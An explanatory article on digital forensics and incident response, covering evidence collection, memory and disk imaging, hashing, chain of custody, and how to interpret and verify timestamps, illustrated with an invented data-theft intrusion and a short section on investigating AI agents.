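# Digital Forensics and Incident Response: Reconstructing Compromised Systems and Defending the Timeline

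## What digital forensics and incident response is

Digital forensics and incident response (DFIR) is the work of investigating computer systems that someone has broken into or misused, stopping the damage, and getting the systems running again. A DFIR team has to say what happened and be able to prove it, because the people who receive its findings may have good reason to dispute them: an insurer asked to pay, a regulator, an employee facing dismissal, or a defendant's lawyer.

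Digital forensics and incident response combines two practices. Kent, Chevalier and colleagues (2006), in *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe digital forensics as the application of science to identifying, collecting, examining and analyzing data. The examiner must preserve the data's integrity and keep a strict chain of custody, the record of who held each item and what they did with it. They acknowledge that the field has many definitions. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, use a 2014 US statute's definition of incident response as the "remediation or mitigation of violations of security policies and recommended practices". The same statute defines an incident as an occurrence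 that actually or imminently jeopardizes information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. An attack in progress can therefore count as an incident before any data has gone missing.

### Some basic terms

A server is a computer that provides a service to other computers, such as storing shared files or delivering web pages. A process is a running program. It occupies working memory and disappears when the machine turns off, whereas a file on disk stays. Most systems also keep logs, which are files where software adds a line for each event of a chosen kind, such as a login or a changed setting.

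A user account is an identity on a system, with a set of permissions attached. A credential is whatever proves the right to use that account, typically a password or a digital key. Anyone who obtains the credential can usually log in as the account's owner, and the system's logs will then show the owner's name.

In forensics, an artifact is a single unit of interpretable data that an examiner can extract from a source, such as one line of a log or one setting in the registry (the database that stores Windows's configuration). A hash is a short value that a program computes from data. Changing even one character of the data will almost certainly change the hash, so matching hashes are good evidence that a copy is faithful.

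In a hypothetical intrusion, an attacker steals an employee's remote-access password and uses it to log in to the company's network. The attacker then uses the account to reach a file server, packs customer records into an archive file, and sends the archive to a computer outside the company.

### Why the two halves pull apart

The invented company's staff need their file server, so a responder would like to disable the account, cut the connection and rebuild the server from a clean backup before the next working day. Most of these steps can destroy evidence the examiner needs. Switching the server off loses the running processes and open network connections, and rebuilding it may overwrite the part of the disk where traces of the archive remain. The examiner would rather nobody touched the machine until there was a complete copy.

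Copying data takes time and can disrupt an organization's work. Kent and colleagues give the example of taking a mission-critical system offline for six hours to collect data from its drives, and they leave approval of such a step to management. If a legal case requires the original drives, the organization may have to do without them for years.

NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* fairly plainly favored the responders' priorities. It gave resolving the incident as the main reason for gathering evidence, with legal proceedings as a further possible use. It advised incident handlers against spending much effort on identifying the attacking computer, since the search can be futile and can keep a team from its primary goal of minimizing the business impact. A footnote added that many organizations do not need digital forensics for most incidents. Nelson and colleagues are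 more even-handed. They recommend choosing a strategy for each incident by weighing quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker or investigating more thoroughly, and they accept that every choice has drawbacks.

In the extreme case, some organizations divert an intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment where the intruder can do little harm, and record what happens there. This can yield evidence that no later examination would recover, but it delays containment, and the intruder may meanwhile reach other systems. NIST warned in 2012 that an organization may be liable if it knowingly lets a compromise continue and the attacker uses its machines against someone else. Under both guides, the response team should talk to its lawyers first.

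The conflict is real but easy to overstate. A snapshot of the system taken as soon as anyone suspects an incident serves both sides, and NIST thought it might do more to identify the problem than most other steps available at that stage. Acting too quickly can also do damage. A malicious program may send a regular signal to another machine and overwrite or encrypt the whole disk if the signal fails because a responder has unplugged the network cable. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can lead a team to underestimate an incident, which then continues on machines nobody is monitoring. If the attacker in the invented intrusion had created a second account before anyone noticed the first, changing one employee's password would stop very little, and only an investigation would reveal the second account.

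### Two origins

Police forces first encountered computers mainly as places where criminals kept their records. US sales of personal computers rose from 386,500 in 1980 to more than 4.7 million in 1988, according to figures Michael Noblett of the FBI Laboratory cited in the FBI's *Crime Laboratory Digest* (1992). Drug dealers, embezzlers and people running illegal gambling stored their accounts on these machines. Computer evidence at the laboratory increased so much over a few years that the bureau established a Computer Analysis and Response Team at its headquarters. Most requests it received were for printouts of whatever a suspect's computer contained.

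Even that simple service could change the evidence. Many computer systems of the time updated a file's date to the current one each time someone retrieved it. In its guidelines, the FBI therefore told examiners to write-protect every disk, blocking any change to it, before starting work. Noblett also wanted a documented procedure, since anyone who examined the evidence might have to testify about how they did it.

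Incident response began with an emergency on November 2, 1988, when researchers at Cornell University noticed an unknown program on their computers. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and was later named after its author, the Cornell graduate student Robert Morris Jr. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center, the worm struck an estimated 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers within hours. Gary Anthes writes in Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* that it slowed the network so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), three miles away.

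Nobody had the job of responding to the worm, so two computer scientists at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, led the effort over 72 hours. People at MIT, Berkeley and Utah analyzed the worm's code to learn how it worked, while Scherlis and Squires helped check the fixes and distribute them across the network. The two then recommended a permanent team with staff on duty around the clock, and the Computer Emergency Response Team was formed at Carnegie Mellon University on November 14. Its founders expected many more such teams. In 1990 the teams gained a coordinating body, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Communications of the ACM later counted more than 300 teams sharing information through it.

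The two communities' daily work had little in common at this stage. Noblett estimated in the FBI journal that for every case like the Morris worm, the police faced hundreds or perhaps thousands in which the computer was incidental to the crime and merely held records. A police examiner usually worked on a seized machine that nobody was waiting to use, while the volunteers of 1988 worked on a live network, where their success depended on how fast they could get repairs to other people.

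### The four phases of an examination

By 2006 NIST wanted ordinary organizations to have both forensic and incident response skills in-house. Kent and colleagues wrote NIST's guide for IT departments and security staff, and cautioned readers against using it as a basis for criminal investigations or as legal advice. They divided the forensic process into four phases: collection, examination, analysis and reporting.

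In the collection phase, the team identifies where relevant data may be, then labels, records and acquires it. In the invented intrusion, the obvious sources are the file server and the log of remote logins. Less obvious sources may be outside the company, such as an internet service provider's records, which typically require a court order to obtain. The team ranks the sources by their likely value, how soon the data will disappear and how much effort it takes to get. After copying the data, the team compares hashes of the original and the copy.

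During examination, an analyst extracts the few items relevant to the incident from the collected data. This means searching for names, text patterns and file types, and getting past obstacles such as compression and encryption. A single day's firewall log might hold millions of records, of which only five concern the incident.

In the analysis phase, analysts draw conclusions from the remaining data, usually by combining sources. A network sensor might link suspicious traffic to one server, and that server's log might link the activity to one account. Kent and colleagues note that a methodical analyst may have to decide that the data do not yet support any conclusion. Analysis also overlaps with examination, because analysts typically examine some data, form an idea, and go back for more.

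The last phase is reporting. Where two or more explanations remain plausible, the analyst should try to prove or disprove each one and give each due consideration in the report. In the invented intrusion, the employee might have sent the archive deliberately, and a report that ignored this possibility would be open to challenge. The level of detail depends on the reader, from a short overview for senior managers to a full account for the police, perhaps with copies of the data. The report may also recommend repairs and further places to look for evidence.

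Kent and colleagues describe the process as converting media to data, data to information, and information to evidence. Like most practitioners, they use "evidence" loosely. In strict legal usage, the word covers only what a judge has admitted into a case.

### From a life cycle to a risk framework

The four phases describe an examination, and the response around it has its own stages. For more than a decade, the usual reference for these stages was the 2012 guide, in which NIST drew them as a cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, whose lessons fed into the next round of preparation. In the invented intrusion, disabling the stolen account would be containment, removing anything the attacker had left behind would be eradication, and bringing the file server back into service would be recovery. Teams could move backward,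 for instance when they found another infected machine during a clean-up.

NIST withdrew that guide on April 3, 2025, when it published the final version of its replacement, Revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61. Nelson and colleagues had released a draft a year earlier. Revision 3 replaces the circle with the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself, while Govern, Identify and Protect are broader activities that prepare for it.

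| Phase in the 2012 guide | Functions in Revision 3 |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) |

Improvement, a category within Identify, appears beside every phase from detection onward because lessons are no longer held until the end of an incident. Nelson and colleagues explain that the old circular model suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so an organization that waited until the end to use its lessons would go without them for most of that time.

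The larger change is that NIST removed almost all of the practical instruction. The 2012 guide went as far as listing the contents of a "jump kit", the portable case of equipment that a responder keeps packed. NIST explains in Revision 3 that the details of how to respond change so often, and differ so much between technologies and organizations, that it can no longer maintain them in "a single static publication". Revision 3 instead points readers to online resources and encourages organizations to document their own procedures for the most common kinds of incident.

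Revision 3 keeps the forensic aims as outcomes, giving high priority to establishing the sequence of events and the root cause, and to preserving the integrity and provenance of both the incident data and the investigators' own records. It offers little guidance on how to do so, so the older documents still have a practical use that their official status no longer reflects. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents and cybersecurity, still cites the 2012 guide as its example of the standards that incident response follows.

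### AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through tools, and uses the result to choose the next one. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. It can only produce text on its own, so the surrounding software turns some of that text into commands that open files, run programs or send messages.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes the control loop that an AI agent runs. The agent reads an input and adds it to the model's context, the text on which the model bases its next output. The model produces a strategy, and the agent acts on it through a tool. The agent then observes the result, updates its context and memory, and repeats the loop. For example, a user might type one sentence asking for a summary of last month's invoices, without specifying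 any steps. The agent might then list the contents of a folder, read the file names, open the files that look relevant and write the summary.

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, can send email, control a web browser, manage a calendar and work with the files on its user's computer. Developers have also begun to build agents for investigators. *LLM agents security duality* describes Cyber-Sleuth, an agent designed for the forensic examination of network attacks.

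The DFIR team's question is harder to answer when an agent is involved in the incident. Gruber and Hilgert argue that investigators must establish what the agent did and compare it with what its user "requested, knew, or intended". In the invented intrusion, if an agent with the employee's password had packed the customer records, the file server could have logged the same account opening the same files.

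## Collecting evidence without altering it

In the invented intrusion, the team has to secure the evidence before examining it, whether a thief or an AI agent used the employee's account. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), distinguishes collection, which means gathering the physical items that hold the data, from acquisition, which means copying a defined set of data. Police officers who carry a computer out of a suspect's house are collecting it, but a company that cannot spare its file server usually has to acquire the data and leave the machine where it is.

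The standard ISO/IEC 27037 defines spoliation as making or allowing a change that diminishes the value of potential evidence, and tampering as doing so deliberately. A change that leaves the value intact is not spoliation. For example, an examiner who logs in to a running server adds a line to its log, but this does little harm if the examiner's notes give the time of the login. On a live system, "unaltered" can only mean that the examiner has kept the changes small and can account for them.

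The 2012 edition of the ISO/IEC 27037 standard is still current, according to ISO27001security's commentary page *ISO/IEC 27037*, updated in August 2026. The standard does not cover how to analyze evidence or whether it is admissible in court.

### The order of volatility

Data on a compromised system can last anywhere from seconds to years. In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, published as RFC 3227 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Brezinski and Killalea (2002) advised system administrators to start with the data that will disappear soonest. A network connection may close during the hours it can take to copy a disk, whereas most of the disk's contents will still be there after the examiner has recorded the connection.

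| Example order in RFC 3227 | On the invented file server |
|---|---|
| Processor registers and cache | The values the processor is using at that instant |
| Network tables, process table, kernel statistics, memory | The running archive program, the connection to the outside computer, perhaps the archive's password |
| Temporary file systems | A half-finished archive |
| Disk | The customer records, and traces of any archive the attacker deleted |
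| Remote logs and monitoring data | Remote-access logins and firewall records on other machines |
| Physical configuration, network topology | Which other machines the server could reach |
| Archival media | An older backup for comparison |

The team leaves the server switched on because a shutdown would erase whatever is in memory and could trigger scripts that the attacker has altered to destroy evidence. The examiner also brings programs on read-only media, because the attacker may have replaced the server's own with versions that, for example, leave the archive program out of the process list. Even clean programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can give false results if the attacker has modified it.

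Software cannot faithfully copy the registers because the copying program uses them too, so the examiner begins with the second row. After noting the difference between the server's clock and a reliable one, the examiner lists the processes and connections, saves the lists to another machine and captures the memory. The temporary files come next, then the disk. Brezinski and Killalea recommend working on several devices in parallel but taking one step at a time on each, so a colleague can secure the remote-access log at the same time.

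They offered their list as an example and expected administrators to work out the collection order for each system. If the company's remote-access device overwrites its log every night, copying that log is more urgent than copying the disk.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) publishes consensus guidance for examiners, and its *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition* (version 2.1) uses a slightly different order. It puts processes and connections before memory, and advises taking memory last on machines where the capture may cause instability, since a crash would lose everything still running. SWGDE also cautions that its practices may not apply in incident response, which is a large exception for a DFIR team.

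### Copying a disk

A disk image is a bit-by-bit copy of a whole storage device, including space that no current file uses. Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, so an image may still contain the attacker's deleted archive. SWGDE calls making such an image a physical acquisition. A logical acquisition copies files and folders through the file system, so it misses deleted material.

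Connecting a drive to an ordinary computer can change the drive's contents, because the operating system may update timestamps or write its own files. The examiner therefore removes the drive and connects it through a write blocker. Portland State University's *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media* describes the hardware version, a device between the drive and the examiner's computer that passes on read commands and blocks commands to write, format or erase. NIST publishes test results for these devices.

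A write blocker cannot stop changes that begin inside the drive. A solid-state drive has its own controller, which may clear the remains of deleted files whenever the drive has power. Two images of the same drive can therefore differ even if nobody has tampered with it. Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling (2025), in *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing*, conclude that such drives have made acquisition in the classical sense impossible. That conclusion is too pessimistic for many investigations, because the controller does not change the contents of current files. The loss of deleted data matters a great deal, however, when the case depends on a deleted archive.

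If a company refuses to take its server offline, the team has to copy the disk from the running system, without a write blocker. This may change file dates, and different parts of the image will show the disk at different moments.

### Capturing memory from a running machine

Most capture tools copy memory one small block, called a page, at a time while the machine keeps running. By the time the tool reaches the last page, the first may have changed. Examiners call the resulting inconsistency "smear."

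Ottmann and colleagues define two precise criteria for a better memory capture. For each memory region *r*, a snapshot *s* records a value *s(r).v* and the time *s(r).t* when the tool copied it. The snapshot is instantaneous if *s(r).t* is the same for every region, which normally requires freezing the machine. It is quasi-instantaneous if some instantaneous snapshot would have contained the same values, even if the tool copied them at different times.

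On the file server, the tool might copy the list of open connections just before the attacker opens a new one. Some minutes later it copies another page, which by then contains a count of the bytes the attacker has sent over it. The capture now includes the byte count but not the connection, a combination that never existed in the server's memory.

One remedy is copy-on-write. If a program is about to change a page that the tool has not yet copied, the system copies the page before allowing the change. The finished capture matches the memory as it was at the start. This works best from a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). A hypervisor can also pause a virtual machine during the capture, so the team should ask early whether the file server is a virtual machine.

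Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, measured the smear in memory captured from machines that are not paused. They recorded a Linux system during a capture, then replayed the recording and traced every change the kernel made to memory. They did this ten times on a desktop with 4 GiB of memory, a few office programs open and nobody using it. The captures took nine minutes on average and seventeen at most.

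In all ten captures, the tables that map a program's memory to physical pages were inconsistent for at least two programs. In six, the kernel's tables were inconsistent too. In one capture, pages belonging to the desktop's graphical environment appeared to be inside a word processor and an email program. An analyst could mistake these pages for code that an attacker had injected.

Oliveri and Balzarotti conclude that these captures give a "completely untrustworthy picture" of memory, but their figures are more mixed. About 23% of the kernel's records of processes had an inconsistency, compared with only about 1% of its records of open files. Their machine was idle and had little memory, and a busy server would probably produce more inconsistencies. The analyst can check the memory image against the process list that the examiner saved before the capture.

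Capturing memory also changes it. While the LiME tool copied the 4 GiB, the kernel wrote 38 GiB of data and touched about 574,000 pages, more than half the machine's memory. With AVML, a Microsoft tool that runs outside the kernel, it wrote 68 GiB and touched about 797,000 pages. These writes can destroy data the tool has not yet copied. They can also change pages after they are copied, leaving the saved versions inconsistent with pages copied later.

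The destination of the copy matters even more. On a smaller test machine with about 262,000 pages, saving the capture to a disk in the usual way touched about 249,000 of them, while sending it over the network touched 488. Oliveri and Balzarotti recommend the network for this reason, and the team in the invented case would be wise to use it.

Ottmann and colleagues knew of no published research on how often smear produces signs of incriminating evidence that was never in memory. The misplaced pages show that smear can produce something similar, but ten captures are too few to estimate reliably how often.

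### Many machines, and machines in the cloud

When an attacker may have reached 400 laptops, imaging them all is impractical. In a targeted collection, the team instead copies chosen items from each machine, such as its login records and the list of programs that start automatically. SWGDE accepts this where there are many devices or large amounts of data, or where the legal authority to search is narrow. The method misses deleted data and anything the team did not think to collect, and the collecting software leaves traces on every machine it runs on. Targeted collection is a sensible way to find the three or four laptops that need a full image.

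Cloud customers have no drive to remove, but they can usually ask the provider for a snapshot, a copy of a virtual disk as it stood at one moment. A disk snapshot leaves out the machine's memory, including any data not yet written to the disk. Customers can also export logs, but only of events the provider chose to record, and only while the provider keeps them.

SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection*, a draft from June 2025, warns that data from third parties vary in quality and often come from staff without forensic training. It recommends hashing the original delivery on receipt and making a separate working copy. Download links usually expire, so the team should save the files at once and record where they came from.

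### What a matching hash proves

While an imaging program copies data, it computes a hash, which the SWGDE draft calls the acquisition hash. When the copy is complete, the program reads the image back and computes a verification hash. If the two match, the image contains the data that the program read. Anyone who later doubts the image can recompute the hash and compare it with the recorded value. Because analysis can alter data, examiners work on a second copy, which they check the same way.

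The choice of hash algorithm matters a little. ISO/IEC names MD5 and SHA-1 as common choices, but researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 value. Such matches take deliberate work on the files and are very unlikely to happen by accident. The SWGDE draft recommends hashing evidence with more than one algorithm.

A matching hash shows that the copy has not changed since someone computed the first hash, but not that the data were true, complete or untouched before then. If the attacker deleted several lines from the file server's log at two in the morning and the team made its image at nine, every later check would succeed even though the lines were missing. The checks would also succeed if the imaging program had skipped a damaged part of the disk.

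A memory capture can't be compared with the original because the machine's memory has since changed. The hash can show only whether the file the tool produced has been altered since it was hashed. It can't detect smear, the inconsistencies that arise when memory changes during the capture.

Someone who can replace both a forensic image and its recorded hash can make them match, so the team should keep the hash where the holder of the image cannot edit it. Hash-chained logs extend hash checking to a growing series of entries. Courts have their own rules for authenticating copies.

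### The custody record

The chain of custody connects the image to the people who handled it. Brezinski and Killalea list what the record must contain:

- where, when and by whom the evidence was discovered and collected
- where, when and by whom it was handled or examined
- who had custody of it, for what period, and how they stored it
- when and how it changed hands, including any shipping numbers

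The SWGDE draft also calls for a description or unique identifier for each item, and for the record to be made at the time of collection. In the invented case, the entry for the memory capture might show that an examiner made the capture at 9:40, locked the drive in a safe at 11:15, and sent it to an outside laboratory two days later under a courier's tracking number. The hash value belongs with the team's collection notes.

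Nelson and colleagues observed in NIST's 2025 guidance that teams might not follow formal custody procedures in every incident, since most malware incidents will not lead to a prosecution. The data still count as evidence, which NIST defines broadly as "grounds for belief or disbelief". A team seldom knows at the start whether an incident will end in a dismissal or a lawsuit. Starting a custody record takes a few minutes, and nobody can honestly reconstruct one a year later.

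Nelson and colleagues note that investigators can record their own actions in a paper logbook, on video or through automatic session logging. These records also help analysts distinguish traces left by investigators from those left by the attacker. The SWGDE draft warns that live collection "can alter and create evidence", so an analyst who finds an unfamiliar login at 9:32 needs to know whether the attacker or a colleague logged in.

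### An encrypted machine that must stay on

Full-disk encryption reverses the usual advice to remove the drive. While the machine is running, the key is normally in memory and the files are readable. If the examiner cuts the power and images the drive through a write blocker, the image may be exact but unreadable.

SWGDE notes that a live acquisition may be the only chance to get data from an encrypted system. While the machine is on, the examiner should export the encryption keys, copy the readable files and save any open documents. A memory capture may also contain the key. An examiner who removes the drive may be unable to decrypt it, even with the user's password, because many computers have a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that ties the encrypted data to that machine. Changing the startup settings to boot from the examiner's media can also make the machine discard its stored key. Without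 a separate recovery key, the data may then be permanently lost.

On the invented company's server, the team would first ask the IT department for the recovery key, which its management system may have stored. If the company later allowed a shutdown, the team could make a write-blocked image and use the key to decrypt a copy. Without the key, the team has to accept changed file dates and an image that no one can reproduce exactly. SWGDE allows examiners to depart from its practices when circumstances warrant it, provided they document what they did.

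The choice is harder if a program is wiping the disk. The SWGDE draft advises stopping the destruction, which for a desktop computer means pulling the plug. If the machine is encrypted, this could preserve the data but leave the examiner unable to read them.

### A container that disappears with its logs

A container is a packaged program that runs in isolation on a machine it shares with others. Cloud systems start containers when demand rises and delete them when it falls, so a container may exist for only a few minutes. It loses the contents of its memory when it stops. Deleting it normally removes the files written inside it, and often its logs, unless the organization has sent the logs elsewhere.

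Suppose the invented company ran its file service in a container, and the attacker packed the customer records there shortly before midnight. When demand falls at three in the morning, the system deletes the container, so the team has nothing to image when it arrives. The order of volatility doesn't help, because the container's disk disappeared along with its memory. ISO/IEC 27037 offers little guidance here because, according to ISO27001security, it covers traditional systems and media rather than cloud computing.

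Automatic defenses can also destroy evidence. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organizations consider tools that automatically halt infected containers. Halting a container may stop the theft, but it also ends the processes an examiner would want to see. To preserve this evidence, a company could have the system pause the container and copy its memory and files before anything deletes it.

Nelson and colleagues also recommend constantly transferring logs to a small number of central servers. This is meant to help teams correlate events from different sources, but it would also preserve the container's log after the container was gone. The company would still have the template it used to build the container, which shows the program as it was before the attacker arrived. Any log lines that had not reached the central server by three o'clock would be lost, and investigators could not tell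 from a hash of the surviving file how many were missing.

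## What a timestamp proves

The image of the invented company's file server contains thousands of timestamps. The image's matching hash shows that the copy is unaltered, but the server's clock may have been wrong when it recorded those times. An examiner can also misread a correct timestamp by mistaking which event it records. The time "23:52" beside the attacker's archive might be when the archive program started, when it finished, or when someone renamed the file.

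### Four notions of time

*SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) surveys software that searches computers' activity records for intrusions. It distinguishes four notions that analysts use to put activity in order. The examples below come from the invented intrusion. The audit log in the first row is the operating system's record of actions such as starting a program or opening a file.

| Notion | Meaning | Example |
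|---|---|---|
| Event time | The time the recording software assigns to an action, by its own machine's clock | The server's audit log puts the start of the archive program at 23:52:07 |
| Observation time | When the record reaches the system that analyzes it | The central log server receives that line at 23:52:40 |
| File metadata time | A time stored with a file | The archive has a created time of 23:52:08 |
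| Causal order | Which action had to come first, whatever the clocks show | The archive program read a customer file before it wrote the contents to the archive |

If the company's network fails for 20 minutes, the server's log lines arrive 20 minutes late. Their event times are still right, but an analyst who sorts the lines by arrival time may conclude that the archive program started after the attacker had sent the archive.

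Causal order is useful when clocks disagree, but it depends on complete records, because the log must show both the reading of the customer file and the writing of the archive. It also doesn't show how much time passed between them.

### File times on Windows

Most file systems store several times with each file. The modified time is when a program last wrote to the file's contents, and the accessed time is when a program last read them. The changed time is when the file's metadata last changed, so renaming a file updates it. The created time is when the file was created on that disk, which may be long after someone wrote the text inside it.

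Suppose the attacker copies a customer list that an employee last edited in March. Windows gives the copy a new created time but keeps the original's modified time, so the copy seems to have been edited months before it was created. This is normal, and the examiner can infer from it that the file is probably a copy.

NTFS, the usual file system on Windows, keeps two sets of these four times (Bouma, Jonker and colleagues, *Reconstructing Timelines*, 2023). Programs can easily change the standard-information set. Normally only the Windows kernel changes the file-name set (Luh and Galhuber, *Timestamp Patterns in Windows Forensics*). An attacker might give a malicious program a created time from two years ago to make it blend in with the files around it. If the file-name set still shows that the program was created last night, the mismatch may expose the forgery.

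The same mismatch can have an innocent cause. Bouma and colleagues carried out common file operations on Windows versions from XP to 11 and recorded what happened to all eight timestamps. When they moved a file from another disk, the standard-information set kept the old creation time, while the file-name set took the time of the move. An administrator who moved a two-year-old file onto the server last night would leave much the same discrepancy as the forger. To tell them apart, the examiner needs other evidence, such as a trace of the file on the disk it came from.

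Windows can also give a new file the created time of a deleted one. By default, this happens when a program deletes a file and creates another with the same name in the same folder within 15 seconds. The feature is meant for programs that save a document by replacing it, but it applies to any file that meets these conditions.

In *Time for Truth*, Galhuber and Luh show that some applications do not follow the usual rules at all. They also tested seven forgery tools and a script of their own, and could detect the altered times in all cases but one. But eight tools are a small sample, and a skilled attacker may use none of them. A time in whole seconds is a common sign of forgery, because NTFS records times to a small fraction of a second. However, a file copied from a USB stick may also have a last-modified time in whole seconds, because many sticks use the older FAT file system, which rounds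 that time to a multiple of two seconds.

Because many causes can produce the same timestamps, Bouma and colleagues wrote a program that works backward from a file's eight timestamps and lists every sequence of operations that could have produced them. The program covers only the operations they included and assumes the clock never went backward. An examiner can use the list to test a favored explanation against the alternatives.

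Accessed times need caution. Windows Vista, 7 and 8 did not update them by default, and since 2016 Windows 10 has done so by default only on volumes smaller than 128 GB. Even when Windows does update an accessed time, it can take up to an hour to write the new time to disk, and a crash before then loses it. If the invented server keeps its customer records on a larger volume, an old accessed time on them is no evidence that the attacker didn't read them.

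### Skew, drift, time zones and resolution

Schatz, Mohay and Clark (2006) list clock skew, drift, local time zones and tampering as reasons to doubt computer timestamps. Skew is the difference between two clocks at the same moment. If the file server's clock reads 23:50 when the remote-access device's clock reads 23:53, the skew is three minutes. Drift is a gradual change in that difference. A clock that gains one second a day will be a minute ahead after two months, so the skew an examiner measures on the day of collection may differ from the skew on the night of the attack.

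NTFS stores times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so they do not depend on the computer's time zone. FAT stores local times without a time zone, so the examiner has to find out which one the computer that wrote them was using. In places that put their clocks back in autumn, local times are also ambiguous for one hour each year, because a time such as 1:30 can occur twice that night.

Resolution is the smallest time difference that a timestamp can express. NTFS stores times in units of 100 nanoseconds, whereas for a file's last access, FAT stores only the date. Fine resolution does not make a timestamp accurate. If the system clock is ten minutes slow, the NTFS timestamps it produces will also be ten minutes slow.

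An investigator may face several of these problems at once. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* describes an attempt to line up the logs of a firewall and two web servers whose clocks had not been synchronized. The time zone difference was obvious. The analyst hoped to correct the remaining skew by shifting the times a little, but this would not work because the attack's duration differed between the logs.

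Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) checked the clocks of more than 8,000 web servers over more than six months and found only about 74% within 10 seconds of UTC. Operating systems now commonly synchronize their clocks by default, so the proportion may well be higher today. An examiner still has to check the clock on the machine under investigation, because it could be wrong even if most servers' clocks are accurate.

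### When one event surely came first

In the invented intrusion, the remote-access device records a login with stolen credentials at 23:41:10, and the file server records that a customer file was opened a few seconds later. If the file was actually opened before the login, someone else may have opened it, perhaps the employee in the office.

Heinzl and Nissl give the rule for such cases. When clocks are the only evidence, one event surely precedes another only if their timestamps differ by more than the sum of the clock error bounds. A clock's error bound is the furthest its timestamps can be from the true time, including any rounding. For timestamps *a* and *b* with error bounds *δ(a)* and *δ(b)*, the event at *a* surely came first if

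*b* − *a* > *δ(a)* + *δ(b)*.

Suppose the remote-access device is accurate to within 2 seconds and the file server to within 5, which makes the sum 7 seconds.

- With a gap of 4 seconds, the server's timestamp is 23:41:14. The login could have happened as late as 23:41:12 and the file could have opened as early as 23:41:09, so the order is uncertain.
- With a gap of 8 seconds, the server's timestamp is 23:41:18. The file opened no earlier than 23:41:13 and the login happened no later than 23:41:12, so the login came first.

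When two timestamps are too close together to establish the order of events, other evidence may settle it. If the server's records show that the request for a file arrived over the connection that the login opened, the login must have come first, whatever the clocks show. The order is also easier to establish on a single machine, where a constant clock error shifts both times equally and so preserves their order.

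The examiner has to justify the bounds, which is usually harder than the arithmetic. A bound of five seconds might be reasonable if the server's log shows a successful synchronization an hour before the login, but without such a record it is a guess. Heinzl and Nissl found no numeric bound on the remaining clock error in any of the detection systems they audited, although any system that orders events on different machines by timestamp alone depends on one.

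### Time anchors

In *Was the clock correct?*, Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) recount the murder trial of Richard Dabate, who claimed that a masked intruder had killed his wife, Connie, at around 9:05 on a December morning in 2015. Her Fitbit had recorded movement on and off until 10:05. The defense argued that the Fitbit's times depended on the device it synchronized with, whose clock could have been wrong. The prosecution's expert considered an error of an hour very unlikely, and Dabate was convicted in 2022, but Vanini and colleagues think the defense had a fair point.

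One proposed way to check a clock is to use time anchors. A time anchor is an artifact with two times for the same action, one from the machine's own clock (*T(S)*) and one from a reliable outside source, such as a web server (*T(E)*). The skew at that moment is *T(E)* − *T(S)*.

To test the idea, they set a virtual machine's clock back by about three hours and made a Google search. The browser history recorded the time as 13:10:52, but the address of the results page contained a time from Google, 16:05:55. The skew of 2 hours 55 minutes matches the change they had made.

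The method can also make a correct clock look wrong. On a second machine, whose clock was correct, a search was made at 10:45, and its tab was closed and then reopened at 11:34. The address still contained Google's time from the original search, so an examiner who compared it with the local time of the reopening would think the clock was 49 minutes fast. Some pages in that machine's browser cache had server times that differed from the local clock by hours or days. An examiner should therefore use several anchors from independent sources.

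A file's creation time is harder to check because creating a file usually involves no outside clock. Anchors before and after the creation might show that the system clock was right both times, but someone could have set it back and then corrected it in between. A file created at 15:02 on a clock five hours slow would have a creation time of 10:02, and could appear to fall between two good anchors from that morning.

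Vanini and colleagues therefore also look for anomalies, which are signs that the clock jumped. In another test, they set the clock back by almost four hours. The browser history recorded visit 117 at 16:55:34 and visit 118 at 13:21:29. The Windows security log also recorded the change, with the old and new times. In the same test with a correct clock, the nearest anchors were more than an hour from the file's creation on either side. Vanini and colleagues considered these anchors weak evidence on their own, but somewhat stronger once a search had found no anomalies.

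The method was tested on only a few Windows machines, and only with the clock moved backward. It also assumes that the outside source is right and that the suspect can't control it. The second assumption would fail for a laptop that takes its time from the suspect's own phone.

### How easily could someone have changed it?

Time anchors test the clock, but an attacker can leave the clock alone and alter a stored time afterward. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024), in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, offer a framework for judging how easy that would have been. The examiner considers seven factors for each source of timestamps:

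- whether the user can see it
- whether the user has permission to change it
- whether the machine has software that can edit it
- whether there are traces of someone using such software
- whether it is encrypted
- how difficult its file format is to edit
- how regularly it is organized, since regular data are easier to alter in bulk

Each factor gets a score from 1 (low concern) to 3 (high concern). The scores are not meant to be added up, because a 3 for visibility and a 3 for permissions indicate different kinds of weakness.

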